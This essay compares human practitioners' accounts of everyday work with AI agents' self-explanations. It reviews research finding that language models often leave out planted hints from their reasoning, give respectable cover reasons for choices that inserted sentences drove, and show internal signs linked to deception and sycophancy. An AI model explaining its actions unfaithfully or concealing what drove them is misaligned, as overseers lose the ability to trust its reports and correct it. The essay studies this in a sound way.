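# AI self-explanations and human practitioner accounts as evidence about everyday work

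## What accounts of work are for, and what counts as an AI account

Much of what safety researchers know about everyday work comes from accounts, meaning what people say about how and why they did a piece of work. Nurses, air traffic controllers and engineers describe their shifts to interviewers, and researchers use these descriptions to work out how organisations operate on days when nothing goes wrong. AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search, email or code execution, now do some office work. They also produce accounts: when asked "why did you do that?", an agent will reply with a fluent paragraph of reasons. Researchers have long experience of how far to trust human accounts and which precautions to take with them, but how much of that experience applies to AI accounts is an open question.

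A shop sells kitchen goods online. Under its written policy, a customer who returns an item within 30 days of ordering gets a full refund, and after that gets only store credit. A customer writes on day 36 to return an unopened kettle that cost £40. The message is angry and threatens a bad review. The order record shows that the courier did not deliver the parcel until day 13. A human clerk gives a full refund. In a second case with the same facts, the shop's back-office AI agent does the same. A month later, the manager responsible for the policy reviews both cases and decides that the refunds were right, because the 30 days ought to run from delivery. An investigator then asks the clerk and the agent why they departed from the policy. Both answer that the parcel came late, so it was fair to count from the day it arrived.

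That answer may be true of both the clerk and the agent, of only one, or of neither. The clerk may have paid because the sum was small and the queue was long. The agent may have paid because the customer threatened a bad review, and would have done the same for a parcel that came on time. Even a good outcome doesn't reveal the reason, since each of these causes leads to the same refund. The shop needs to know the reason because the manager should amend the policy if lateness drove the decision, whereas if the threat did, the next polite customer with a late parcel will get store credit instead of a refund.

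### Why safety researchers study work that goes right

Investigators usually study work after a failure. Safety-II, an approach that the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, gives them a reason to study successful work too, such as a correct refund. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) explains the approach for healthcare by contrasting it with Safety-I, in which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong and investigators look for the part that failed. Safety-II instead defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, and investigators try to understand how people ordinarily achieve this.

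Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that if an activity fails once in 10,000 times, a safety department that studies only the failure ignores nearly all of its evidence. They put the rate of harm in hospitals higher, at somewhere between a few percent and 10 percent of admitted patients. Studying successes might still reveal little about failures if the two had separate causes, so their argument also depends on the claim that both have the same source. Procedures cannot foresee every condition, so people adjust. They set up the conditions they need, make up for missing time or information, and avoid situations they know to be harmful. These adjustments are approximate and nearly always good enough, but occasionally several of them combine badly. On this view, an investigator who wants to explain a wrong refund should first find out how the clerk normally deals with late parcels. Hollnagel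 and his co-authors therefore advise giving frequency priority over severity when choosing events to study. They present the two approaches as complementary, and expect the older methods to go on handling the many simple failures.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the contrast in *Safety III* (2020), objecting that Safety-I bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. Her objection weakens Hollnagel's picture of the field more than the case for interviewing clerks, which depends only on the claim that people regularly depart from the prescribed procedure and that this often helps.

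The white paper also distinguishes people from machines. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that a technological component either works or fails, and they credit humans with adjusting to the variation that machinery cannot absorb. An AI refund agent that looks up a delivery date and sets the policy aside does not fit well in the machine category. Whatever goes on inside it, its behaviour varies with circumstances in ways that nobody wrote down beforehand, and this kind of variation is what made ordinary human work worth studying.

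Work that goes well leaves few records, since regulators demand detailed reports on accidents and none on what works well, so an investigator has to interview people or watch them work. *Finding What Goes Right*, a guide on the website for FRAM, Hollnagel's method for modelling how the parts of a job affect one another, ranks interviews first and field observation second, on the grounds that the people who do the work are the best source on it. Its sample questions cover what sets an activity going, what the person does when information is missing, what they have to tolerate, and what everyone takes for granted. It also recommends interviewing two people together, because they often discover that they do the same job quite differently. In *Implementing resilient health care*, Hollnagel (2018) gives a shorter list of questions for a pilot project: what worked well today and why, and whether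 anyone had to change priorities, reorder the work or ask for help.

Some trades are harder to observe than others. *The normal work of creating reliability*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on Safety-II in software companies, notes that engineers mostly work alone at a computer, where an observer sees little, and suggests that interviews are probably the best source there. The same is true of the refund clerk. The agent's case is nearly the opposite, because software can store every message and action.

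### Work as people imagine it, do it and tell it

*Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how someone in fact does it, in one case or routinely. It traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist, adds work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed to make four basic varieties, in a passage reproduced in Hodges' Model's *Welcome to the QUAD* (2019). The four overlap, though never completely. In the shop, the written policy is work-as-prescribed, the manager's belief that staff apply the 30-day limit is work-as-imagined, and checking the delivery date and paying anyway is work-as-done.

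Rules sometimes make a gap between imagined and actual work unavoidable. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel describes Australian nurses who were told to take equipment trolleys everywhere but could not wheel them into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. He thinks managers should study such workarounds to see what would make the job easier, and he treats gaps between imagined and actual work in general as a source of information.

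Work-as-disclosed is the variety that matters most for accounts. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, uses the term for whatever people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves. For an investigator, it is the version of their work that practitioners choose to tell a given listener. The clerk may tell a colleague over lunch that she always pays out on small sums, but talk to the investigator about fairness. Shorrock says such differences can arise because the speaker does not know enough about the work, struggles to convey its technical detail, or fears the consequences of telling. In *Mind the Gap*, Shorrock (2021) labels one region of his diagram "Taboo". It covers things that people do but do not disclose, and that are not usually prescribed by procedures or imagined by outsiders. One of his examples is preparing intravenous injections.

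Even a frank speaker may be describing something other than the work itself. Hollnagel notes that people imagine their own work as well as other people's. He considers the mismatch easy to correct, because people do the work soon after planning it and quickly notice the difference. An interview a month later lacks that closeness in time. Shorrock (2020) argues more generally, in *Proxies for work-as-done*, that investigators almost never examine the activity itself and rely on stand-ins for it. Interviews, observers' notes and logs of an agent's run are all stand-ins.

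### Collecting accounts: hassle narratives

Interviews and observation take time that hospitals rarely have. Mark Sujan, a human factors researcher, developed a quicker method based on written stories, which he describes in *Learning from Everyday Work* (2022). Staff write in their own words about something that caused them problems in the past week, or that made them approach their work differently. They can send the story through a website, by email or on paper. A member of their own unit, rather than a distant risk department, reads the stories for themes and removes sensitive details. The team then discusses the stories, and volunteers take charge of the changes.

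Sujan calls the stories hassle narratives and chose "hassle" as the prompt deliberately. After a patient is harmed, concerns about blame affect everything people say, whereas hassles happen daily and people like to complain about them. A writer who begins by complaining about a staff shortage usually goes on to describe what she did about it, such as warning other departments and rearranging the work, and that description is the evidence about work-as-done. In one story from a pharmacy, a technician reports that the CT scanner is down and 37 patients are waiting, so a repair later that day could bring a surge of work. The writer promises the lead clinician to ask the clinical director how they might prepare. Sujan draws attention to how the staff warned one another and to ways of supporting that, where a conventional analysis might recommend a more reliable scanner.

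After a pilot in one hospital, ten hospitals took up the method. Sujan evaluated it at two English ones, in a radiology department with about 90 staff and a surgical emergency admissions unit, visiting monthly for 18 months. Some changes were small, such as colour-coding the admissions unit's drip stands because other wards kept borrowing them. Others involved more than one department. For example, radiographers had trouble with short-notice, uncoordinated requests to bring mobile imaging machines to operating theatres. They used the collected stories to open talks with the theatre manager, which led to an electronic booking diary and a standard procedure. Sujan considers the conversations the more important result.

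The evaluation shows that accounts can start useful changes. It is weaker evidence that the accounts were accurate, because its own data were also accounts, taken from diaries kept by the people running the method and from interviews with staff. And because staff are prompted to report hassles, the method misses habits that don't bother them, such as a clerk's counting from the delivery date without a second thought.

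Reviews of the wider field report similar findings. *Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 studies of how care adapts to changing conditions. Of these, 29 used only qualitative methods and seven combined qualitative and quantitative methods. Researchers used direct methods such as focus groups and surveys, or indirect ones such as observation and simulation, and the reviewers could not yet identify a gold standard. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) screened 5,298 records and kept 22 articles, which described 16 tools for healthcare staff. Five of the tools had not been tested empirically. Staff generally welcomed the tools, but most studies measured success by asking staff, and only a few used objective measures such as antibiotic consumption or cardiac arrests.

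Some researchers do combine interviews with observation. For *Exploring the role of leaders in enabling adaptive capacity in hospital teams* (2022), two researchers spent 115 hours observing hospital teams, mostly by shadowing their members at work, and also used interviews and documents. For *Nurses’ challenges and strategies for safeguarding care quality and safety* (2025), Dutch researchers shadowed staff on two wards chosen for good results and interviewed them alone and in groups. Such designs let a researcher compare what a nurse reports with what she did, but few hospitals could use them routinely.

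### What an AI agent leaves behind

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one of them and repeats. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. To make an agent, they wrap the model in ordinary software that supplies the task, any relevant documents and a list of tools. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, say to look up an order, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The refund agent repeats this loop several times as it reads the email, opens the policy, fetches the order record, issues the payment and writes a reply.

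The transcript is the stored record of the messages, actions and tool results in one run. It shows that the agent fetched the order record before it paid. It does not contain the computation inside the model that led from the record to the payment, so it reveals about as much about the reasons as a video of the clerk's screen would. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text in the form of reasoning, before they answer or act. Developers may store it with the transcript, though some show outsiders only a condensed version. Each new piece of text a model writes depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the action that follows, but showing that it did in a particular case requires separate evidence.

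A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. The phrase "the agent explained that the parcel was late" could refer to any of three different texts:

- Working written before the action. Before paying, the agent writes that the parcel arrived on day 13, that only 23 days have passed since then, and that a refund seems fair. The clerk's nearest equivalent is a note she scribbles while making up her mind.
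- A summary written at the end. Having paid, the agent closes the case with a line such as "refunded in full owing to late delivery". It composes this for a reader, with the steps of the run available as text. The clerk makes an entry in the case file.
- An answer to a later question. A month on, the investigator puts the question to the model, usually by supplying the old transcript and asking about it. The model writes something new. The clerk gives an interview.

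These three texts differ in what information the model had, who it was writing for, and whether the action could still change. A finding about one may not hold for the other two.

### Plausible, faithful, complete

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what produced the behaviour, and completeness is how much of that it includes.

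The kettle example shows that an explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. If the agent would have paid anyone who threatened a bad review, its explanation about late delivery is plausible but unfaithful. If it pays only when a parcel is late and the customer also makes a threat, the same explanation is faithful as far as it goes, because lateness did make a difference, but it omits the threat, which the manager most needs to know about. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, as it would if the agent paid because its instructions happened to include a sample refund for a kettle. No account, including the clerk's, lists every cause, so completeness depends on whether the omissions would change what the listener does next. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but needs other evidence to judge faithfulness and completeness.

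### The argument for carrying the methods over

Anyone who proposes to question the agent much as they would question the clerk relies, spelled out or not, on an argument with four premises:

1. Human accounts of work are unreliable in known ways. People confabulate (they give sincere reasons without access to the real causes), they reinterpret events once they know the outcome, they have skills they cannot put into words, and they fear blame.
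2. Certain methods of asking and checking make human accounts usable as evidence all the same.
3. AI accounts are unreliable in the same ways.
4. The methods rely only on features that humans and AI systems share.

If all four premises hold, the methods should make AI accounts usable too. The first two concern people, and the reviews of everyday-work research suggest that the second has less support than its wide acceptance implies. The third is easy to accept too quickly, because errors in two accounts can look identical but have different causes. The fourth can fail even if the third is true. An interviewer who asks the clerk to recall the afternoon of the refund relies on her having been there and remembering some of it, but a model reading last month's transcript for the first time may have no such memory.

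## Confabulation: giving reasons without access to the causes

Confabulation, in which someone sincerely gives a reason without access to the real cause, is easily mistaken for lying. Suppose the clerk refunded the kettle because the threat of a bad review unsettled her, but she tells the investigator that she did it because of the late delivery. She is confabulating if she never noticed the effect of the threat and believes her own answer, but lying if she knows about it and would rather not admit it. Her account can also fail because she misread the delivery date, which is a factual error, or because she has forgotten the afternoon and says so. Forgetting becomes confabulation only if she supplies a plausible reason and mistakes it for a memory.

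A post-hoc rationalization is a justification that someone composes after settling on a choice, so it played no part in making that choice. It can overlap with confabulation or lying. The clerk is also confabulating if she offers the justification sincerely, and lying if she knows her real reason was different. A confabulated reason can still be true, as when the clerk only guesses that the late delivery decided the matter and happens to be right.

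The investigator hears the same sentence in every case, but the remedies differ. A promise of confidentiality may get the truth from a clerk who is lying, and seeing the order record may remind one who has forgotten. Neither helps much with a clerk who confabulates, because she is already saying everything she believes.

### People who explain choices they did not make

Researchers can detect confabulation only if they know the real cause from some source other than the person's account. Some people with epilepsy provide an unusually clear case because surgeons treated them by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, and the halves no longer communicate. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test he and Joseph LeDoux ran on such patients. They showed a snowstorm to one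 patient's right half, which controls the left hand, and a bird's foot to the left half, which controls the right hand and speech. Each hand then pointed to a matching picture, the left to a shovel and the right to a chicken. The researchers asked why the left hand had chosen the shovel. The half that controls speech had not seen the snowstorm, but the patient replied at once that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

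The patients certainly lacked access to the causes, because a surgeon had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. It is less clear how far the result extends to other people. Gazzaniga does not say how many patients answered this way or how often. He also warns that generalising even from one person to another can be dangerous, because his first three patients turned out to have unusual language abilities in the right half of the brain.

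In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people with intact brains do something similar every day. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. The psychologists found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

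Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about a cause judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking back at their own thinking. The shoppers would therefore cite good knitting, which seems like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, and not the pair's position on the right. If this is correct, someone who was never in the situation should be able to give the same reasons.

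Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Another group, the observers, read only one-line descriptions of the details and guessed their effects. The two groups' estimates correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

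Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where common opinion is clear about what counts as evidence. The participants' estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the observers' at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because they compare group averages across only five features and could hide individuals who knew their own peculiarities. Other psychologists later reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants had some access to their reasons.

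The stocking study has a similar limitation. The four-to-one ratio shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced, and someone who praised the knit of the right-hand pair may have been telling the truth. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect confabulation in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of each person's choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three of those times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

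Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 percent. The others explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. But not all of these explanations were invented, because a few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

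The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that an interviewer can't tell invented reasons from real ones by how sure or specific they sound. The participants also seem to have been sincere. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but been afraid to mention it. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, and that truthful reporting is what needs an argument. The experiment doesn't establish this, because someone holding the photograph she really chose may remember why she chose it, and the swap takes away that reminder.

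### How much this says about ordinary work

Critics usually object that the researchers designed these experiments to hide the cause, and that nobody has much at stake in choosing a pair of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at predicting what would influence people, because most of the features they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did have one. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a hidden influence can be necessary for a choice without being its most important cause.

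Higher stakes do not seem to remove the effect. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched samples of jam and tea after shoppers had chosen between them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. According to the British Psychological Society, the detection rate did not change in a variation meant to test whether people lacked motivation. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), McLaughlin and Somerville applied the method to investment and pension decisions, and they report that many people miss the switch even when researchers account for attention and engagement.

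A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), accepts the stocking study's data but disputes the conclusion. It argues that the study tests whether people know the causes of their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might therefore describe her deliberation accurately without knowing what influenced it. This may be an adequate defense of introspection, but it is little help to the shop's manager, who wants to know the cause.

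The evidence closest to working life is more encouraging. Researchers asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighed each piece of information, then compared the answers with the weights that best predicted their judgements. The studies found serious discrepancies, but Nisbett and Wilson point out that nearly all of them also found some correspondence. They attribute this to explicit rules the professionals had learned about what ought to count. They expect some correspondence among university admissions officers and car mechanics too, and more of it where they get regular feedback on how well they follow the rules.

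On that view, the clerk's account of a routine refund should be reliable. If she says she paid because the customer returned the item within 30 days, she is stating the rule she was following. The kettle refund departed from the rule, so her training doesn't specify the reason for it. Most people would think of the answer "it came late, so it was fair", whether or not it was her actual reason. Safety-II researchers most want to hear about such departures, but accounts of them have the least support from formal rules.

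### Planting a hint in a model's question

Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs meant to cue their answers to later questions. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent, and across eight such cues the average rate of the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

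Experiments on language models follow much the same plan. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language models don't always say what they think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added features to a question that would bias the answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in where the right answers appeared, and found that these swayed the models without appearing in their chains of thought. The version now in common use has four steps:

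1. The researcher puts a multiple-choice question to the model, which answers B.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with one addition that points to a wrong answer, say a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model now answers C, the remark probably made the difference, because nothing else in the question has changed.
4. The researcher reads the chain of thought from the second attempt. If it argues for C from the subject matter and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer, and to that extent it is unfaithful.

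The third step needs caution because a model's answers can vary between attempts, and it might occasionally switch to C without any hint. Repeating each version many times would show how often that happens. The fourth step shows only an omission. The arguments for C in the chain of thought may also have influenced the answer, just as a shopper swayed by position may really have liked the knit. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath observe in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that such a test can detect only failures to mention the feature the researcher chose in advance.

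Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that, when a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

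Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, five written into the question and one made by reordering the answers. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little relation to model size. The measured rate also depended heavily on how Young counted acknowledgments. In his main method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His alternative method first searched for words that suggested a hint, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgment, then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

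| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

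The large gap in the professor row probably arises because many chains of thought mentioned the professor without giving his opinion as a reason. A refund agent could do the same with the threat, noting that the customer was angry and then arguing entirely from the delivery date. An investigator who searched the transcript for the word "review" would find it and might wrongly conclude that the agent had been open about the threat's influence.

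These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may all have contributed. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

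Young searched for telltale words separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer, a comparison that matters for anyone who reads only an agent's final answer. He found them in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought and 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a closing note in the refund case could omit the threat even though the chain of thought discusses it.

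Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. The experiment covered only one model and one type of puzzle, but if the pattern is general, agents' explanations will be least informative about what helped them when the work goes well.

### Planting a reason in the model's own working

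The closest counterpart to the card trick is an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included Einstein more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was either a hatred of humans or, in a milder version, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected item then appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of lists, depending on the model and the reason. Chains of thought can therefore influence what a model does, which tests based on omitted hints do not show.

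The researchers then asked why the item was missing. Most answers gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as favouring a diversity of fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reason in 70.9 percent of runs and the hateful one in 17.9 percent. The corresponding figures were 35.3 and 5.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 14.2 and 1.0 percent for the small Qwen3-8B. These averages appear to include runs in which the item had stayed on the list. DeepSeek-R1 followed the planted sentence less often than the others did, so its averages probably understate how often it disclosed a reason it had acted on.

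This experiment resembles the one on choice blindness. In both, someone tampers with the record of a decision and then gets a smooth explanation that doesn't fit how the decision came about. But the people with the wrong photograph had lost track of their choice, whereas the models could apparently still read the planted sentence, since some of their answers described it. Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reason four times as often as the hateful one. Lack of access doesn't explain that difference, so something about the content of the reason affected whether the model repeated it.

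Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. They also found that patterns of activity inside the models associated with deception and with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, were strong while the models wrote these explanations. This is evidence that the explanations are not random mistakes. It is weaker evidence of an intention to mislead, because training a model not to write hateful sentences might produce the same omission, and the same patterns might appear whenever a model tries to justify an awkward omission.

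### Models that no longer take the hint

Hint tests face an objection much like the one about stockings. They can expose an unfaithful explanation only when a planted cue changes the model's answer, and better models may stop following such cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If a hint changes only five answers in a thousand, the researcher has five chains of thought to read, all from questions on which the model was unusually easy to sway. A model might then look better because it resists hints, even if it is no more honest in explaining answers that something else has influenced. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They prefer to measure whether an explanation helps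 someone predict the model's behaviour on similar cases, and by that measure the explanations they tested were useful.

The models that Young tested still switched to wrong answers when hints suggested them. Averaged over the six kinds of hint, the switching rate ranged from 20.2 percent of attempts for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. General ability did not clearly protect against this, since those two models scored within a few points of each other on the questions without hints. However, Young's hints were blunt and he tested no proprietary models, so the objection may still hold for the strongest systems.

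The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the refund agent. A capable model may ignore a professor's opinion about a chemistry question because it can work out the answer. Whether to make an exception for an angry customer has no answer it can work out in this way, so a threat might sway the decision however good the model is at chemistry. A shop therefore cannot take an agent's resistance to exam hints as a sign that its explanations of refunds are faithful.

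### What would show it in the refund case

To test the clerk's explanation, the investigator would have to look at her other decisions. If she regularly pays customers who threaten bad reviews, even when their parcels came on time, and refuses polite customers whose parcels came late, then late delivery is probably not why she pays. Even so, she might have made an exception for the kettle. To call her answer confabulation, the investigator would also have to rule out a lie, perhaps by finding out what she told a colleague that day. As in the card trick, the investigator could hand her the file of a refund she had refused and ask why she paid it. If she gave a convincing reason, that would prove she can invent one, but not that she invented one for the kettle.

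The cause is easier to establish for the agent, because the investigator can rerun the case without the threat, then with the threat but with the parcel on time. If the agent reliably pays when there is a threat and refuses when there is none, whatever the delivery date, its explanation was unfaithful, but not necessarily confabulated. Suppose the agent wrote before paying that a bad review would hurt the shop, then later told the investigator that only the date mattered. If the investigator had given it that part of the transcript, it did not lack access to the cause. If the threat appears nowhere in its working, the cause may lie in computation that the transcript does not record, and the agent is more like the patient explaining the shovel.

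The clerk and the agent certainly both have a supply of ready-made reasons. People learn from those around them why someone might pay a refund, and a language model learns it from its training data, which is full of people's explanations of what they did. Either can give "the parcel came late" as a reason from the facts of the case alone.

The comparison between the clerk and the agent is uncertain when it comes to sincerity. The clerk is sincere if she believes what she says, and the investigator can check this by, for example, asking again when she has nothing to lose or noticing whether she acts on it. It is not clear what would count as a model believing one explanation while writing another. Internal patterns associated with deception might eventually help settle that, if researchers could show that they appear when a model's explanation departs from something it represents as true,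 and not merely when the subject is awkward. For now, "unfaithful" is the safer word for the agent's answer, because using it doesn't require assuming anything about what the model believes.

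## What a self-explanation adds to what an observer could infer

Suppose the investigator already has the policy, the customer's email, the order record and fifty of the shop's other refund decisions. She could write an explanation of the kettle refund herself, so asking the clerk or the agent is useful only if the answer contains something she could not have worked out. Researchers say a speaker has privileged access when it has information about its own decision that a well-informed outsider could not infer. The clerk may know, for example, that she had decided to pay before she looked up the delivery date, which nothing in the file shows. Nisbett and Wilson looked for privileged access in people by comparing participants with observers, and AI researchers have made similar comparisons for models.

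An eloquent self-explanation can add nothing to what an observer could infer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to guess which of several texts a teenager had written, then revealed the right answer and asked the models to explain their mistakes. One model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, mostly, it seems, to criticise its own reasoning. It was the most self-critical model in the study, but its guesses were also the most influenced by the stereotype. Its diagnosis may well have been correct, but anyone who had seen the wrong guess and the right answer could have made it, and making it was not associated with better judgement.

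Models may not have privileged access at all. When a model pays a refund, its internal computation contains the information that led to the payment. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces its explanation in a separate computation, which starts from text that already includes the answer and need not use that information. The model could build a plausible story from the answer alone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. However, the same network does both computations, so a tendency that made it pay might also influence what it writes about paying. Researchers have to test whether that happens.

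### Predicting the next decision

As an alternative to hint tests, Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. One of their examples concerns heart disease:

1. A model reads a description of a patient, answers whether he has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take from the same dataset a second patient who differs from the first in no more than two recorded features, such as age.
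3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the answer and the second patient. It guesses how the first model will diagnose the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers put the second patient to the first model and check both guesses.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical. The other four covered income, bank marketing, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Five different models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

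The measure they calculate is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of its errors. A score of 1 would mean that they made prediction perfect, 0 that they made no difference, and a negative score that they made predictions less accurate. The gain is divided by the original error rate because a predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time has only 10 points left to gain.

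All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B is also a small model, but it scored higher than GPT-5.2 (34.7 percent) and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4 percent). Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones, so a shop that pays for a stronger agent can't assume it will explain itself better.

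No explanation could have scored 1, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different attempts. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' explanations reached about 35 percent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. A fully faithful explanation would also include the possibility that the model might have answered differently, and the researchers never saw one that did.

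They also compared two of the three kinds of text that an agent can leave behind. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than chains of thought did, although the chains of thought averaged five times the length. Young found that chains of thought mention hints far more often than final answers do. These findings can both be true if the longer text contains more of the causes but makes them harder to pick out from everything else the model considered. An investigator who wants to know whether the threat played any part should read the chain of thought, while one who wants the agent's general rule might do better with the short explanation.

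### Explanations that mislead every reader

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger ones mostly fell between 6 and 9 percent.

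In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would go straight on again, and the explanation did not mention sex.

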